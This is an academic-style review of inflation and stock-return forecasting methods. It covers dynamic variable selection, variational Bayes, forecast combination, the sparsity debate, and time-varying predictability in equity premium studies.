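The price surge after the pandemic let economists observe the Phillips curve under extreme conditions for the first time in decades. *The Bones and Shapes of the Phillips Curve* (2025) uses data on US metropolitan areas and measures labour market tightness as the ratio of job vacancies to unemployed workers. Before the pandemic, inflation responded little to moderate changes in tightness, but the much larger shift during the pandemic coincided with the price surge. The paper presents this as preliminary evidence for the threshold effects that Benigno and Eggertsson proposed in 2023.

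That is better evidence for a non-linear curve than for a return of forecasting power. The labour market and inflation moved together, but this does not show that someone watching vacancies in early 2021 would have forecast the surge better than UC-SV. Slack also differed less between cities, with the standard deviation of the study's measure falling from 0.74 before the pandemic to 0.34 afterwards, which makes the effect of slack harder to separate from national shocks. The episode also fits poorly with Dotsey and colleagues' finding that Phillips curves helped mainly in weak economies, because the labour market in this surge was unusually tight.

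For supply measures, the longer forecasting record comes from the triangle model. Stock and Watson used it to forecast consumer price inflation with and without its supply variables, which are food, energy and import prices and price controls. Including these variables reduced the forecast error in all four sub-periods from 1977 to 2007. In 2001–07, for example, the error relative to UC-SV fell from 1.34 to 1.11. Supply variables therefore helped even in years when the model forecast less accurately than the benchmark, and it would be surprising if they had stopped being informative in a surge that involved energy prices and shortages.

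These three years are too few to support a firm conclusion about either slack or supply. They contain only three non-overlapping annual forecast errors, compared with 14 in Clark and McCracken's period. A model with a threshold in slack will need another very tight or very weak labour market, and forecasts made before the outcome, to show that it can identify a pocket while it is happening.

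## Inflation with hundreds of predictors: choosing variables period by period

Dynamic model averaging runs a separate model for every possible set of predictors, so each additional predictor doubles the number of models. Researchers can download hundreds of quarterly series that might help forecast US inflation, and Koop and Korobilis (2023) set out to use 439 of them at once.

With p predictors, choosing one set for the whole sample means choosing among 2ᵖ models, a number with 133 digits when p is 439. If predictors matter only in short windows, the forecaster has to choose a set in each of T periods, which gives 2ᵀᵖ possible sequences of models. Over 231 quarters, that number has more than 30,000 digits. Estimation is as hard as selection. A regression with an intercept, two lags of inflation and 439 predictors has 442 coefficients. If each can change every quarter, there are 102,102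 values to estimate from 231 observations, which is possible only under strong assumptions.

### A prior that switches predictors on and off

Koop and Korobilis build these assumptions into a prior, a probability distribution that describes an unknown quantity before the data are taken into account. They start from the time-varying parameter regression, in which each coefficient follows a random walk. They then add that the coefficient of predictor j in period t comes from one of two normal distributions centred on zero, a wide one if the predictor is relevant in that period and a very narrow one if it is not:

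βⱼₜ ~ (1 − γⱼₜ) · N(0, c·τⱼₜ²) + γⱼₜ · N(0, τⱼₜ²)

Here γⱼₜ is 1 if predictor j belongs in the model in period t and 0 otherwise, and τⱼₜ² is the variance of the wide distribution, which the algorithm updates from the data. The constant c is 0.0001, so the narrow distribution's standard deviation is one hundredth of the wide one's. George and McCulloch introduced a version with constant coefficients in 1993.

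To estimate the inclusion probability, the algorithm compares how well each distribution accounts for m, its current estimate of the coefficient:

inclusion probability = π·wide(m) / [π·wide(m) + (1 − π)·narrow(m)]

Here wide(m) and narrow(m) are the heights of the two normal curves at m, and π is the general probability that a predictor is relevant in that period. If τ is 1 and π is one half, the inclusion probability rises quite sharply with the coefficient, from 7% at 0.02 to 47% at 0.03 and 97% at 0.04. The algorithm also updates π according to how many predictors are in the model. If only ten of 439 are in, π falls to 2.5%, and the inclusion probability for a coefficient of 0.04 falls from 97% to 43%.

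The inclusion probability in turn affects how much of the coefficient carries over into the next period. Let w be the variance of the random shock to the coefficient, and v the variance that the on–off prior allows. The algorithm carries forward a fraction v/(v + w) of the previous value before it uses the new observation. With w = 0.01, roughly what Koop and Korobilis assume at the start, it carries forward 99% of the coefficient for an included predictor (v = 1) and 1% for an excluded one (v = 0.0001). This pulls the coefficient back to zero when a pocket closes, which an ordinary random walk does not do.

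#### Why they shrink the coefficient and not its change

Koop and Korobilis could instead have put the on–off prior on the change in each coefficient, βⱼₜ − βⱼₜ₋₁. Switching off the change keeps the coefficient at its previous value. If that happens in most periods, the coefficient stays constant for long stretches, with a few breaks. This is awkward for pockets of predictability. If a coefficient jumps from zero to 0.5 when a pocket opens, it must jump by exactly −0.5 when the pocket closes to drop the predictor. Any other jump leaves a remainder that adds noise to later forecasts.

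Koop and Korobilis report that their prior forecast inflation consistently better than the alternative when there were many predictors, although they do not print those results. They also argue that drifting coefficients have a better record than breaks in forecasting inflation. But in their tables for models without predictors, an autoregression with occasional breaks had smaller squared errors than one with drifting coefficients in 14 of 16 comparisons.

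### What variational Bayes gives up

Bayesian estimation aims to find the posterior, the joint probability distribution of all the unknowns given the data. Economists usually approximate it with thousands of random draws, a method called Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which is very slow with 100,000 coefficients. Koop and Korobilis instead use variational Bayes, which searches a family of simpler distributions for the closest match to the posterior. In these distributions, groups of unknowns, such as the coefficients and the variances, are independent of each other. The algorithm updates one group at a time while holding the others fixed, and stops when the match no longer improves or after 200 rounds.

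Ignoring the dependence between groups can distort the estimated uncertainty even when the average estimates are accurate. Koop and Korobilis accept this because they want point forecasts, and they argue that uncertainty about which model to use matters far more for forecast accuracy than uncertainty about the model's parameters.

Bernardi, Bianchi and Bianco (2023), in *Dynamic variable selection in high-dimensional predictive regressions*, measured what is lost by using variational Bayes instead of MCMC. They estimated a related model with both methods on simulated data with three predictors. The two posteriors overlapped by about 80% for a coefficient that was always relevant and by about 75% for one that was always zero, and the variational Bayes posteriors were tighter. Variational Bayes took 4.2 seconds and MCMC took 71.5.

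In an earlier draft, Koop and Korobilis tested their method on simulated data with 200 predictors and 200 observations. Its total squared error in the coefficients was about one hundredth that of a time-varying regression estimated by MCMC, and it took 39 seconds instead of 14 minutes. The gain in accuracy comes mainly from the prior, because the MCMC model kept all 200 predictors at every date. The test also suited the method, since its prior favours few predictors and only four were ever relevant.

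### Forecasting inflation with 439 predictors

The inflation dataset has 440 quarterly series from 1960Q1 to 2021Q4. It combines standard US macroeconomic series with stock portfolios, consumer surveys, commodity prices and indicators for Canada, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. Koop and Korobilis forecast the GDP deflator, the PCE deflator, the consumer price index (CPI) and core CPI, which excludes food and energy. For each of these four price indices, the other 439 series serve as predictors. They estimated every model on the first half of the sample, made forecasts 1, 4, 8 and 12 quarters ahead, then added one quarter of data and repeated this. Unlike in their earlier study, they do not mention using data as first published, so the forecasts probably benefit from later revisions.

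They compared 16 models. Some had no predictors, some used all 439, and others replaced the predictors with 5 or 60 principal components, which are weighted averages that capture as much of the predictors' common movement as possible. The published tables compare squared errors with those of an autoregression on two past values. The table below converts them to root mean squared errors relative to UC-SV, which is harder to beat, and averages them over the four price indices.

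| Forecast | 1 quarter | 4 quarters | 8 quarters | 12 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic variable selection, 439 predictors | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| Dynamic variable selection, 5 components | 0.93 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Dynamic model averaging, 5 components | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.21 | 1.50 |
| Elastic net (constant coefficients), 439 predictors | 0.93 | 1.09 | 1.36 | 1.45 |
| Autoregression with breaks, no predictors | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.05 |
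| Autoregression with constant coefficients | 0.98 | 1.06 | 1.24 | 1.48 |

Dynamic variable selection with all 439 predictors beat UC-SV by 6% to 7% one and two years ahead, and by 4% one quarter ahead. It's impressive that a regression with more than 100,000 coefficients does not overfit badly. The elastic net, which shrinks constant coefficients and drops some predictors, did better one quarter ahead but was 36% worse than UC-SV at two years. Dynamic model averaging was also worse than UC-SV at the longer horizons, although it had beaten it in the 1970–2008 test. The two experiments use different predictors, but the result fits the concern that the older averages mostly reflect the years before 1985.

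The predictors contributed less than a comparison with the constant autoregression would suggest. The autoregression with breaks, which uses no predictors, had an average error at most about 4% larger than that of dynamic variable selection at any horizon. One year ahead, dynamic variable selection beat it by 9% for the PCE deflator, 6% for the GDP deflator and about 1% for the CPI, but did 6% worse for core CPI. The tables include no significance tests, so these differences could be due to chance.

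The core CPI result also changed between versions of the paper. In the draft, which used 443 predictors and data up to 2018, the model with every predictor forecast inflation one year ahead with a mean squared error 40% below that of the constant autoregression. In the published article, with data up to 2021, the two models had equal errors. The method and dataset had also changed slightly, but the three extra years include the pandemic, when relationships between variables may have shifted abruptly. Even in the draft, Koop and Korobilis thought predictors were probably irrelevant for core CPI, because models without them did almost as well.

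At the two-year horizon, dynamic variable selection and an autoregression with drifting coefficients made identical forecasts until about 2003 for the CPI and 2005 for the GDP deflator. After that, dynamic variable selection was clearly better. At the one-quarter horizon, most differences between models appeared after the 2007–09 recession began. Koop and Korobilis conclude that several potentially short-lived predictors have mattered sporadically, especially since that recession.

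### Which predictors were switched on, and when

Koop and Korobilis plot inclusion probabilities only for a small model of the GDP deflator with an intercept, two lags and five principal components. The intercept and the first lag stay in the model throughout, while the second lag and the components drop out in some periods. Each principal component combines hundreds of series, so the plots do not show which economic variables mattered.

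The pattern also depends on the prior for how fast coefficients can move. When Koop and Korobilis loosened that prior, the inclusion probabilities flipped between zero and one almost every quarter. With a tighter prior, predictors stayed in or out for longer stretches. This is partly because their model treats a predictor's relevance in one quarter as independent, a priori, of its relevance in the next. A pocket is by definition a continuous stretch, but in this model persistence comes only from the slowly moving coefficients.

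Bernardi and colleagues model the persistence of each predictor's inclusion directly. They write each coefficient as βⱼₜ = bⱼₜγⱼₜ, where bⱼₜ follows a random walk and γⱼₜ is 1 if the predictor is in the model and 0 if not. The probability that γⱼₜ equals 1 changes gradually through a second random walk, so a predictor that was in the model last quarter is likely to stay in. They also delete a predictor during estimation if its inclusion probability is close to zero at every date, which made their algorithm almost three times as fast as Koop and Korobilis's with 200 predictors.

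In their simulations with 200 periods, the method was better than the others at identifying when a predictor mattered. All methods did worse when a predictor was relevant for only about 20 periods (five years of quarterly data). Two methods that select predictors over a rolling window did worst, with a median F1 score of 0.25 out of 1. The F1 score combines the share of relevant periods found with the share of flagged periods that were correct.

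Bernardi and colleagues applied the method to 229 predictors and data from 1967 to 2022, and they do name the variables. For inflation one quarter ahead, they found:

- Past inflation mattered for both the CPI and the PCE deflator, for the latter mostly in the first part of the sample.
- Industrial production helped to forecast the CPI until about 2008, and real consumer spending did so from 2000 onwards.
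- For core CPI, consumer spending mattered only briefly, around 2020–21, when fiscal stimulus was large.
- Short-term unemployment helped to forecast the GDP deflator from the financial crisis to the end of the sample.

The last item resembles Gordon's result that the Phillips curve works better with short-term unemployment, though here the relationship holds only in part of the sample. Apart from consumer spending in the pandemic, these windows last a decade or more. The estimates use the whole sample, so a forecaster at the time would have seen different probabilities.

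The variables on such lists need careful economic interpretation. Bernardi and colleagues take the negative coefficient on T5YFFM as evidence that tight monetary policy lowers inflation. But T5YFFM is the five-year Treasury yield minus the federal funds rate, and that gap usually narrows when policy tightens. A negative coefficient would then associate tighter policy with higher inflation in the next quarter, the opposite of their interpretation.

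The forecasts by Bernardi and colleagues, made from 1997 onwards, beat an unobserved components model like UC-SV at every horizon and for most of the four price indices. Koop and Korobilis's method lost to this benchmark at every horizon, although it had beaten UC-SV in 13 of 16 cases in their own article. The datasets and periods differ, and Bernardi and colleagues used the earlier version of Koop and Korobilis's method. Each team ranked its own method best, so neither ranking is firm evidence of which a forecaster should use.

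A revised version, *Scalable Variational Bayes Inference for Dynamic Variable Selection* (2023), extends the method to predictors in predefined groups. Grouping could help when several series carry nearly the same information, because the algorithm might otherwise jump from one to another. An older approach shrinks coefficients without selecting variables. As Bernardi and colleagues describe it, Kalli and Griffin (2014) let the strength of shrinkage on each coefficient change over time, so unimportant coefficients move towards zero. Koop and Korobilis say this method cannot handle hundreds of predictors.

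### Combining forecasts from single predictors

Adämmer, Lehmann and Schüssler (2023), in *Local Predictability in High Dimensions*, avoid the search over combinations of predictors. They never put two predictors in the same regression. Their method has three steps:

1. For each predictor, they run three regressions with an intercept and one coefficient, each with a different forgetting factor. Every regression produces a forecast distribution for the next period.
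2. They rank all these forecasts by past accuracy, giving more weight to recent periods.
3. They average the top few with equal weights and ignore the rest.

In each period, Adämmer, Lehmann and Schüssler choose how many forecasts to average and how fast to discount past accuracy, based on what would have worked best so far. A forecast that drops out can return later, and every step uses only past data. Their article appeared in the *Journal of Business & Economic Statistics* in 2025, but the figures here come from their July 2023 draft.

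For inflation one quarter ahead, they used Koop and Korobilis's data and added forecasts from the 16 models in that study as predictors. Mean squared errors relative to the constant autoregression were 0.95 for the GDP deflator, 0.68 for the PCE deflator, 0.94 for the CPI and 0.95 for core CPI. Only the PCE result was statistically significant. The average root mean squared error is about 0.92 relative to UC-SV in Koop and Korobilis's tables, slightly better than any method in the table above.

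The University of Michigan's survey of expected price changes was among the ten most often selected predictors for all four indices, and was also among the most important in the older study with 14 predictors. The gains came mainly around the 2007–09 recession and the pandemic. The size of the selected subset varied widely, and fixing it at a small number or averaging all 1,371 forecasts made the results worse on average.

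#### Daily stock returns and newspaper words

Adämmer and colleagues also forecast daily US stock returns with their method, extending work by Farmer, Schmidt and Timmermann that used four economic predictors and a kernel regression. They combined eight economic signals, including dividend yields, interest rates and volatility, with the daily frequency of 12,288 word stems in 793,013 economics-related articles from the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*. Using three forgetting factors for each signal and word stem gave them 36,888 candidate forecasts a day.

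They evaluated the forecasts from 1999 to 2021 against the prevailing mean. With economic signals alone, the Clark–West statistic was 0.14, which is no evidence of predictability. With the words added, it was 1.48, significant at 10% but not at 5%. A strategy that held more shares when the forecast was high had an alpha of 2.54% a year with economic signals alone and 4.23% with the words added. Random forests and three other machine-learning methods did not produce a significant Clark–West statistic with either set of predictors.

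The method never selected an economic signal when the words were available. In an additional test starting in 1967, the economic signals were useful until the 1980s and less so afterwards. Adämmer and colleagues conclude that text has provided valuable signals over the last two decades, while the predictive power of economic indicators has largely disappeared.

The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is modest. Most of the improvement in squared error came in one episode, between 2002 and 2005. Over the whole period, the method used only 121 of the signals, many of them with no obvious connection to the economy. Adämmer and colleagues explain that the method often averaged many words to reproduce the prevailing mean, in effect making no prediction. During the profitable episodes it relied on a few strong signals, including "hardwood", which they link to the housing market. That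 link is plausible, but a reader could find an explanation for many words after the fact.

The results are less likely to be due to chance because selection used only past data, and adding 10,000 series of random noise left the results almost unchanged. Keeping the coefficients constant within each regression improved the results. The useful flexibility came from switching between predictors, as Koop and Korobilis had found for inflation with dynamic model averaging.

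### The illusion of sparsity

A model is sparse if only a few predictors have non-zero coefficients, and dense if many have small ones. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021) argued in *Economic Predictions with Big Data: The Illusion of Sparsity* that a short list of selected predictors may come from the method's assumptions and not from the data. If a prior allows only a few predictors into the model, the estimates will contain only a few, however many actually matter.

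Density is plausible in economics. *Benign Overfitting in Economic Forecasting via Noise Regularization* (2023) argues that a few unobserved forces, such as productivity, drive many outcomes, and that researchers choose predictors because they reflect these forces. Suppose that 100 series each equal the same hidden factor plus independent noise with the same variance as the factor. The best forecast of the factor uses all 100, each with a coefficient of about 0.01, and captures 99% of its variance. The best forecast from any five captures 83%. A selection method could therefore forecast fairly well with five series, but its choice of those five would be arbitrary.

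Giannone and his co-authors used a prior that allows for both sparse and dense models. Its two unknowns are q, the probability that a predictor has a non-zero coefficient, and how strongly the method shrinks the non-zero coefficients. A low q with weak shrinkage gives a sparse model, and a high q with strong shrinkage gives a dense one. They made every value of q equally likely in advance and estimated both unknowns from the data. According to *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity* (2020), the estimates pointed away from sparsity in five of their six economic applications. Giannone and his co-authors concluded that researchers should not assume sparsity without strong statistical evidence.

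The objection applies to dynamic variable selection. Koop and Korobilis use a setting, h₀, that controls the width of both distributions in their prior, and they raise it with the number of predictors, from 1 for five components to 12 for sixty and 100 for all 439 series. Their updating formula implies that, with π at one half, a coefficient must be at least 0.025, 0.09 or 0.25 respectively to reach an inclusion probability of 50%. In the 439-predictor model, a hundred genuine coefficients of 0.01 would all look irrelevant, but they could still affect the forecast because the narrow distribution at h₀ = 100 has a standard deviation of about 0.08. So a low inclusion probability does not mean that a predictor has no influence, and good forecasts do not show that the model has selected the right predictors. Koop and Korobilis acknowledge that sparsity may be unfounded in some economic settings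 and say that shrinkage also works for dense models.

#### Replies to the objection

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity* reruns the test with different priors and argues that the finding of density is itself sensitive to the prior on the coefficients. If that is right, the six applications do not settle whether economic data are sparse, but this does not support any particular short list of predictors either.

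Pockets of predictability could make a model that is sparse in every period look dense over the whole sample. Suppose that five of 100 predictors are relevant at any time, each with a coefficient of 0.5, and that each predictor is relevant equally often. A regression with constant coefficients would find 100 coefficients of about 0.025. Giannone and his co-authors tested for sparsity over whole samples, so their result does not rule this out, but it doesn't support it either, because a hidden factor would produce the same pattern.

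*Forecasting macroeconomic data with Bayesian VARs* (2022) compares sparse and dense priors in models that forecast several variables jointly, and concludes that which does better depends on the variable and the period. *Inducing Sparsity and Shrinkage in Time-Varying Parameter Models* (2019) sets small coefficients to zero after estimation. This often improved forecasts in models with 20 variables and made little difference in small ones, but it tended to make forecasts worse during recessions. The gains in inflation forecasts from large sets of predictors also came mostly around recessions, so a method that imposes the same degree of sparsity in every period may drop predictors when they are most useful.

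## Stock returns: unstable predictors and time-varying coefficients

Economists who forecast stock returns usually forecast the equity premium, the return on shares minus the short-term interest rate. They have spent decades testing much the same predictors, and four of them appear in most studies:

- the dividend–price ratio, which compares the past year's dividends on the S&P 500 with the level of the index
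- the Treasury bill rate, the interest rate on short-term US government debt
- the term spread, the yield on long-term government bonds minus the Treasury bill rate
- realised variance, the sum of squared daily returns over a period, which measures how much prices have swung

In theory, these variables predict returns because they are related to the compensation investors demand for risk. When investors become more nervous, they want a higher expected return to hold shares. Prices fall until shares offer that return, so dividends are high relative to prices and later returns should be higher than usual. Interest rates and the term spread move with the business cycle, which affects how much risk people will bear, and variance measures risk directly. Returns can therefore be predictable even in an efficient market, where prices reflect all available information.

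The same theory implies that the predictability should be weak, because required returns change slowly while news moves prices by several per cent in an ordinary month. Farmer and colleagues also point out that when investors start to demand a higher return, prices fall immediately, so the data first show a rising dividend–price ratio alongside bad returns. Someone estimating the relationship would at first infer that a higher ratio predicts lower returns, when it actually predicts higher ones.

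Even weak predictability can be valuable. Welch and Goyal quote a rule of thumb from John Campbell and Samuel Thompson that an investor's gain from a forecast is roughly its out-of-sample R² divided by the investor's risk aversion, often set at 3. A monthly R² of 0.5% is then worth about 0.17% a month, or 2% a year. An R² of 5% would be worth 20% a year, which is hard to believe in a market where so many people look for profitable patterns. A real predictor therefore probably has a monthly R² of about 1% or less.

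### Forecasting gains bunched in a few years

Welch and Goyal ran the same test on the predictors that earlier articles had recommended, using annual data that go back to 1872 for some predictors. They forecast the next year's equity premium out of sample and compared the forecasts with the prevailing mean. To judge significance, they simulated 10,000 histories in which the predictor had no effect and compared the actual result with the simulated ones.

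Twelve predictors, including the four listed above, were not significant even in-sample. Out-of-sample R² was −2.06% for the dividend–price ratio, −2.42% for the term spread, −3.37% for the Treasury bill rate and −27.14% for realised variance, which forecast very badly between 1930 and 1933. Only the equity share of new issues (the proportion of companies' new financing that comes from shares instead of debt) beat the prevailing mean significantly in the annual data, with an R² of 2.04%.

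Monthly forecasts looked slightly better. Campbell and Thompson had argued that no reasonable investor would expect shares to earn less than Treasury bills, so Welch and Goyal also tried replacing negative forecasts with zero. Several predictors then beat the prevailing mean over the whole test, but not over its last 30 years, ending in 2005.

| Predictor (monthly forecasts, negative ones set to zero) | Out-of-sample R², whole test | Last 30 years |
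|---|---|---|
| Dividend–price ratio | 0.17% | −1.09% |
| Treasury bill rate | 0.25% | −1.06% |
| Term spread | 0.21% | −0.81% |
| Equity share of new issues | 0.30% | −1.00% |
| Cross-sectional premium | 0.15% | −0.41% |

The cross-sectional premium compares the valuations of stocks that react strongly to the market (high-beta stocks) with those of stocks that react weakly.

Welch and Goyal's graphs of the cumulative squared error difference show that much of the predictors' success came from the recession of 1973–75, which followed a sharp rise in oil prices. The S&P 500 fell from 108 in October 1973 to 64 in September 1974 and was back at 95 by June 1975. In the annual data, the dividend–price ratio did best from 1937 to 1984, and over half of its gain came from this recession. The monthly term spread gained more during the recession than over the entire test, so it had a net loss in the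 remaining years.

These gains could reflect a pocket of predictability, but the evidence is weak. Welch and Goyal note that the important years were consecutive and unusual, and so are not independent observations. But they also accept that nobody could have identified such years in advance without a model, so a model that forecast them well deserves some credit. Success across several predictors adds little evidence, because they were all responding to the same recession, and the Treasury bill rate is one of the two rates that make up the term spread.

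Some economists objected that out-of-sample tests have low power (they often miss real predictability) because early forecasts rely on little data. Welch and Goyal answered that forecasts would then be poor early in the sample and better later, but they found the reverse. Their explanation is that most of the models are unstable or spurious.

The 2024 update by Goyal and colleagues uses data to the end of 2021 and covers 29 newer variables as well as the original 17. Most of the newer variables failed, but the researchers conclude that a few variables still perform reasonably well. Welch, Goyal and Zafirov called the overall performance disappointing in an earlier version with data to 2020, *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*.

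They wanted a good predictor to be significant in-sample and to have similar coefficients in both halves of the sample. This is sensible for an investor who wants a dependable forecast. However, a variable with one strong pocket would usually fail this test, so the failures may include both worthless predictors and briefly useful ones.

### Breaks, and patterns that investors trade away

A predictor's record can deteriorate because its coefficient changed or because its early success was luck. In *Instability of return prediction models* (2006), Bradley Paye and Allan Timmermann tested for changed coefficients using Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron's method for detecting breaks at unknown dates. The method splits the sample where separate regressions fit best, and keeps a split only if the fit improves by more than a search over all possible dates would produce by chance. According to Taylor's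 *Detecting Regimes of Predictability* (2019), Paye and Timmermann found significant breaks for many of the countries whose stock indices they studied.

Other researchers disagree about whether and when the breaks happened. According to Dangl and Halling, a 1997 study by Luis Viceira found no break in the relationship between the dividend yield and returns, while Martin Lettau and Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh dated shifts in the average dividend–price ratio to 1991 if they allowed for one shift, and to 1954 and 1994 if they allowed for two. Their model's forecasts were worse than those of the no-predictability benchmark, because in real time they could not date a shift reliably or estimate its size.

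Even a confirmed break would not establish a pocket, which needs a second break back to zero.

*Elusive return predictability* (Timmermann, 2008) gives a reason to expect short pockets. Investors are always searching for forecasting models. Suppose some discover that a high term spread precedes high returns. They buy shares whenever the spread is high, which raises prices immediately instead of over the following months. The later returns shrink, the pattern disappears, and investors look for a new one. Timmermann tested a range of models on US stock returns and found that they forecast poorly most of the time, with "relatively short-lived periods" of modest predictability.

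Welch and Goyal's finding that predictors did well early and badly later fits the argument that investors trade such patterns away. The dividend–price ratio fits less well. According to Welch and Goyal, a book published in 1920 already explored dividend ratios, yet the predictor's best years began in 1937 and lasted almost half a century.

Trading also can't remove predictability that compensates investors for risk. If expected returns are high in a recession because people are afraid to hold shares, knowing this does not make them less afraid. Dangl and Halling interpret their results this way.

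### Coefficients that drift at several speeds

Dangl and Halling forecast monthly returns on the S&P 500 from May 1937 to December 2002, using 13 predictors from Welch and Goyal's data. Each coefficient follows a random walk, and a forgetting factor controls how fast it drifts. They tried factors of 1.00 (constant coefficients), 0.98 and 0.96. In monthly data, the two lower values let the estimates adapt fairly quickly. Two years after a lasting jump in a coefficient, the estimate has moved about 38% of the way to the new value at 0.98 and 62% at 0.96.

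The 13 predictors and a constant can form 16,383 sets, so allowing three speeds of coefficient change gives 49,149 models. Dangl and Halling start with equal weights and update them each month as in dynamic model averaging, except that they do not discount older evidence.

Models with a factor of 0.98 consistently held more than 80% of the weight. Models with constant coefficients did well for the first 15 years, began to lose weight in 1955 and had almost none from 1974 onwards.

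The table shows p-values from Clark–West tests against the prevailing mean. Each column ends in 2002.

| Model | From 1947 | From 1965 | From 1976 | From 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all models, drifting coefficients included | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Average of constant-coefficient models | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Dividend yield alone, drifting | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
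| Treasury bill rate alone, drifting | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.85 |
| Realised variance alone, drifting | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Cross-sectional premium alone, drifting | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Letting coefficients drift made a large difference to the average of all models, but two of the usual predictors, the dividend yield and the Treasury bill rate, still failed individually after 1976.

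Dangl and Halling measured the economic value of the forecasts for an investor who likes high average returns, dislikes variance and puts between 0% and 150% of wealth in shares. They defined the gain as the extra certain return that would leave the investor equally well off without the forecasts. With drifting coefficients, the gain was 2.6% a year from 1947, 5.8% from 1965, 4.8% from 1976 and 1.8% from 1988, though the last figure was not statistically significant. With constant coefficients, the investor gained 0.2% a year from 1965 and lost between 1.9% and 5.8% a year in the other three periods.

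An investor can gain from inaccurate forecasts. In an appendix, Dangl and Halling forecast returns with a regression on all predictors over the previous 60 months. The forecasts were clearly less accurate than the prevailing mean, but an investor using them still made significant gains of 4% to 7% a year. The gains from drifting coefficients are therefore weaker evidence of predictability than the Clark–West tests.

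The results also depend heavily on the cross-sectional premium, the only individual predictor that did well in all four periods. Researchers proposed it in 2006, after the sample ended, so an investor in 1965 would not have known to use it. Welch and Goyal criticize their own test on similar grounds, because it uses much of the data in which earlier researchers had found the predictors. When Dangl and Halling extended their sample to 2008, the accumulated evidence for drifting over constant coefficients suddenly dropped to zero when this variable left the dataset. The average of all models still passed the Clark–West test on the longer sample.

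#### Where the forecast uncertainty comes from

The averaging method also lets Dangl and Halling split the variance of next month's return into four parts:

Var(r) = noise + coefficient error + disagreement between sets of predictors + disagreement between speeds

The noise is the variance that would remain even if the forecaster knew the right model and its coefficients. Coefficient error arises because each model estimates its coefficients from limited data. The last two parts measure how much the models' forecasts differ. Dangl and Halling split the variance using a standard identity, in which total variance equals the average variance within groups plus the variance of the group averages. They apply it first with the three speeds as groups, then within each speed with the sets of predictors as groups.

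Noise adds much more to the variance than disagreement between models does. Suppose half the weight is on models that forecast a return of 0.2% next month and half on models that forecast 1.0%. Each forecast is 0.4 percentage points from the average, so the disagreement adds 0.4² = 0.16 to the variance. If monthly returns have a standard deviation of 4%, noise adds about 16, a hundred times as much.

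Of the other three parts, coefficient error made up more than half in most periods. Disagreement about which predictors to use rose in periods of stress, such as the oil price shocks of the 1970s and the months around Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait. Disagreement about speed was usually small.

### Predictability in recessions

Dangl and Halling then sorted the months by the official dates of US recessions, which they had not used in the forecasts. The gains below are in per cent a year.

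| Stage of the business cycle | Months | Gain, drifting coefficients included | Gain, constant coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recessions | 123 | 25.0 | 9.4 |
| Expansions | 665 | 1.6 | −2.0 |
| First three months after a peak | 33 | 47.8 | 30.5 |
| Last three months before a trough | 33 | 6.4 | −6.8 |
| First three months after a trough | 33 | −2.3 | −8.3 |

Recessions made up 16% of the months but produced about three quarters of the total gain. The 33 months right after the peaks, 4% of the sample, produced almost 40% of the gain. The prevailing mean barely changes from month to month, so an investor who relied on it kept a large holding of shares as the market fell. An investor who used the drifting model reduced the holding around the peak and, on average, increased it again before the trough.

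Dangl and Halling connect this with a theory by John Campbell and John Cochrane. In a recession, people's spending falls towards the level they have become used to, so they become less willing to take risks and demand a higher return on shares. The drifting model's forecasts fit the theory because they rose during recessions and peaked near the end. But the gains came mainly from holding fewer shares at the start of a recession, when returns were poor. Compensation for risk can explain why expected returns are sometimes low, but not why they would fall below the return on Treasury bills.

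Sam Henkel, Spencer Martin and Federico Nardari found a sharper contrast between recessions and expansions in *Time-varying short-horizon predictability* (2011). They used regime-switching models, which assume that the market moves between a few hidden states, each with its own coefficients. According to Dangl and Halling, the three found no predictability in expansions, even in-sample. Dangl and Halling did find some, but much less than in recessions and only with drifting coefficients.

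An investor can't use recessions as a rule for when to trust a predictor, because their dates are announced too late. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), which dates US recessions, announced only in December 2008 that one had begun in December 2007. An investor who waited for the announcement would have missed the months in which the forecasts were most valuable. Dangl and Halling's model forecast returns every month, so their investor did not need the dates, but had no way of knowing which forecasts were good.

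Recessions may also be a poor guide to when pockets occur. Farmer and colleagues, who use a kernel regression to find pockets in daily returns, call the connection with recessions "rather weak". They estimate that the stage of the business cycle explains only a very small part of the variation in expected returns, but they mention this in a footnote and do not show the results.

The two findings may be compatible. A method that identifies pockets from recent forecasting success can detect a pocket only after it has lasted some time, and many recessions end within a year. The coding error later found in the published version may also have affected the pocket dates. For now, the recession link has good support in monthly data with many predictors, but there is little reason to use recessions as a proxy for pockets.

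### Drifting coefficients or short-lived predictors?

Some of Dangl and Halling's results are evidence against the claim that predictors are short-lived, although Koop and Korobilis cite them in support of it. Dangl and Halling report inclusion probabilities at four dates between 1964 and 2003. In models with drifting coefficients, the dividend yield, the cross-sectional premium and the book-to-market ratio each had a probability of at least 80% on every date. These predictors mattered for decades, although the size of their effect changed.

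A predictor whose coefficient changes over time can look short-lived in a model that holds the coefficient constant. In models with constant coefficients, the inclusion probability of the dividend yield fell from 72% in 1964 to 25% in 2003. In models with drifting coefficients, it was 94% in 1964 and 91% in 2003. Dangl and Halling point to a November 1982 rule that made it easier for US companies to buy back their own shares. Companies could then return money to shareholders without paying dividends, which changed the relation between dividend yields and future returns. After the rule, the weight on the dividend yield rose in the drifting models and fell in the constant ones.

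However, the method makes predictors more likely to appear relevant for long periods. Because the model weights count all past performance equally, a model that has beaten its rival for 20 years loses its lead only after doing worse by the same margin for another 20. A predictor that mattered only early in the sample could keep a high inclusion probability long after it stopped mattering.

Dangl and Halling also tested coefficients that move back towards zero, which would suit pockets better. Each month they multiplied each coefficient by a number between 0.96 and 0.99 before adding the random shock, and nearly all evidence of predictability disappeared. This is not clear evidence against pockets, because they applied the same multiplier to every coefficient, including the constant, which also pulled the forecast of the average return towards zero. A fairer test would shrink only the predictors'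 coefficients and let each one shrink at its own rate.

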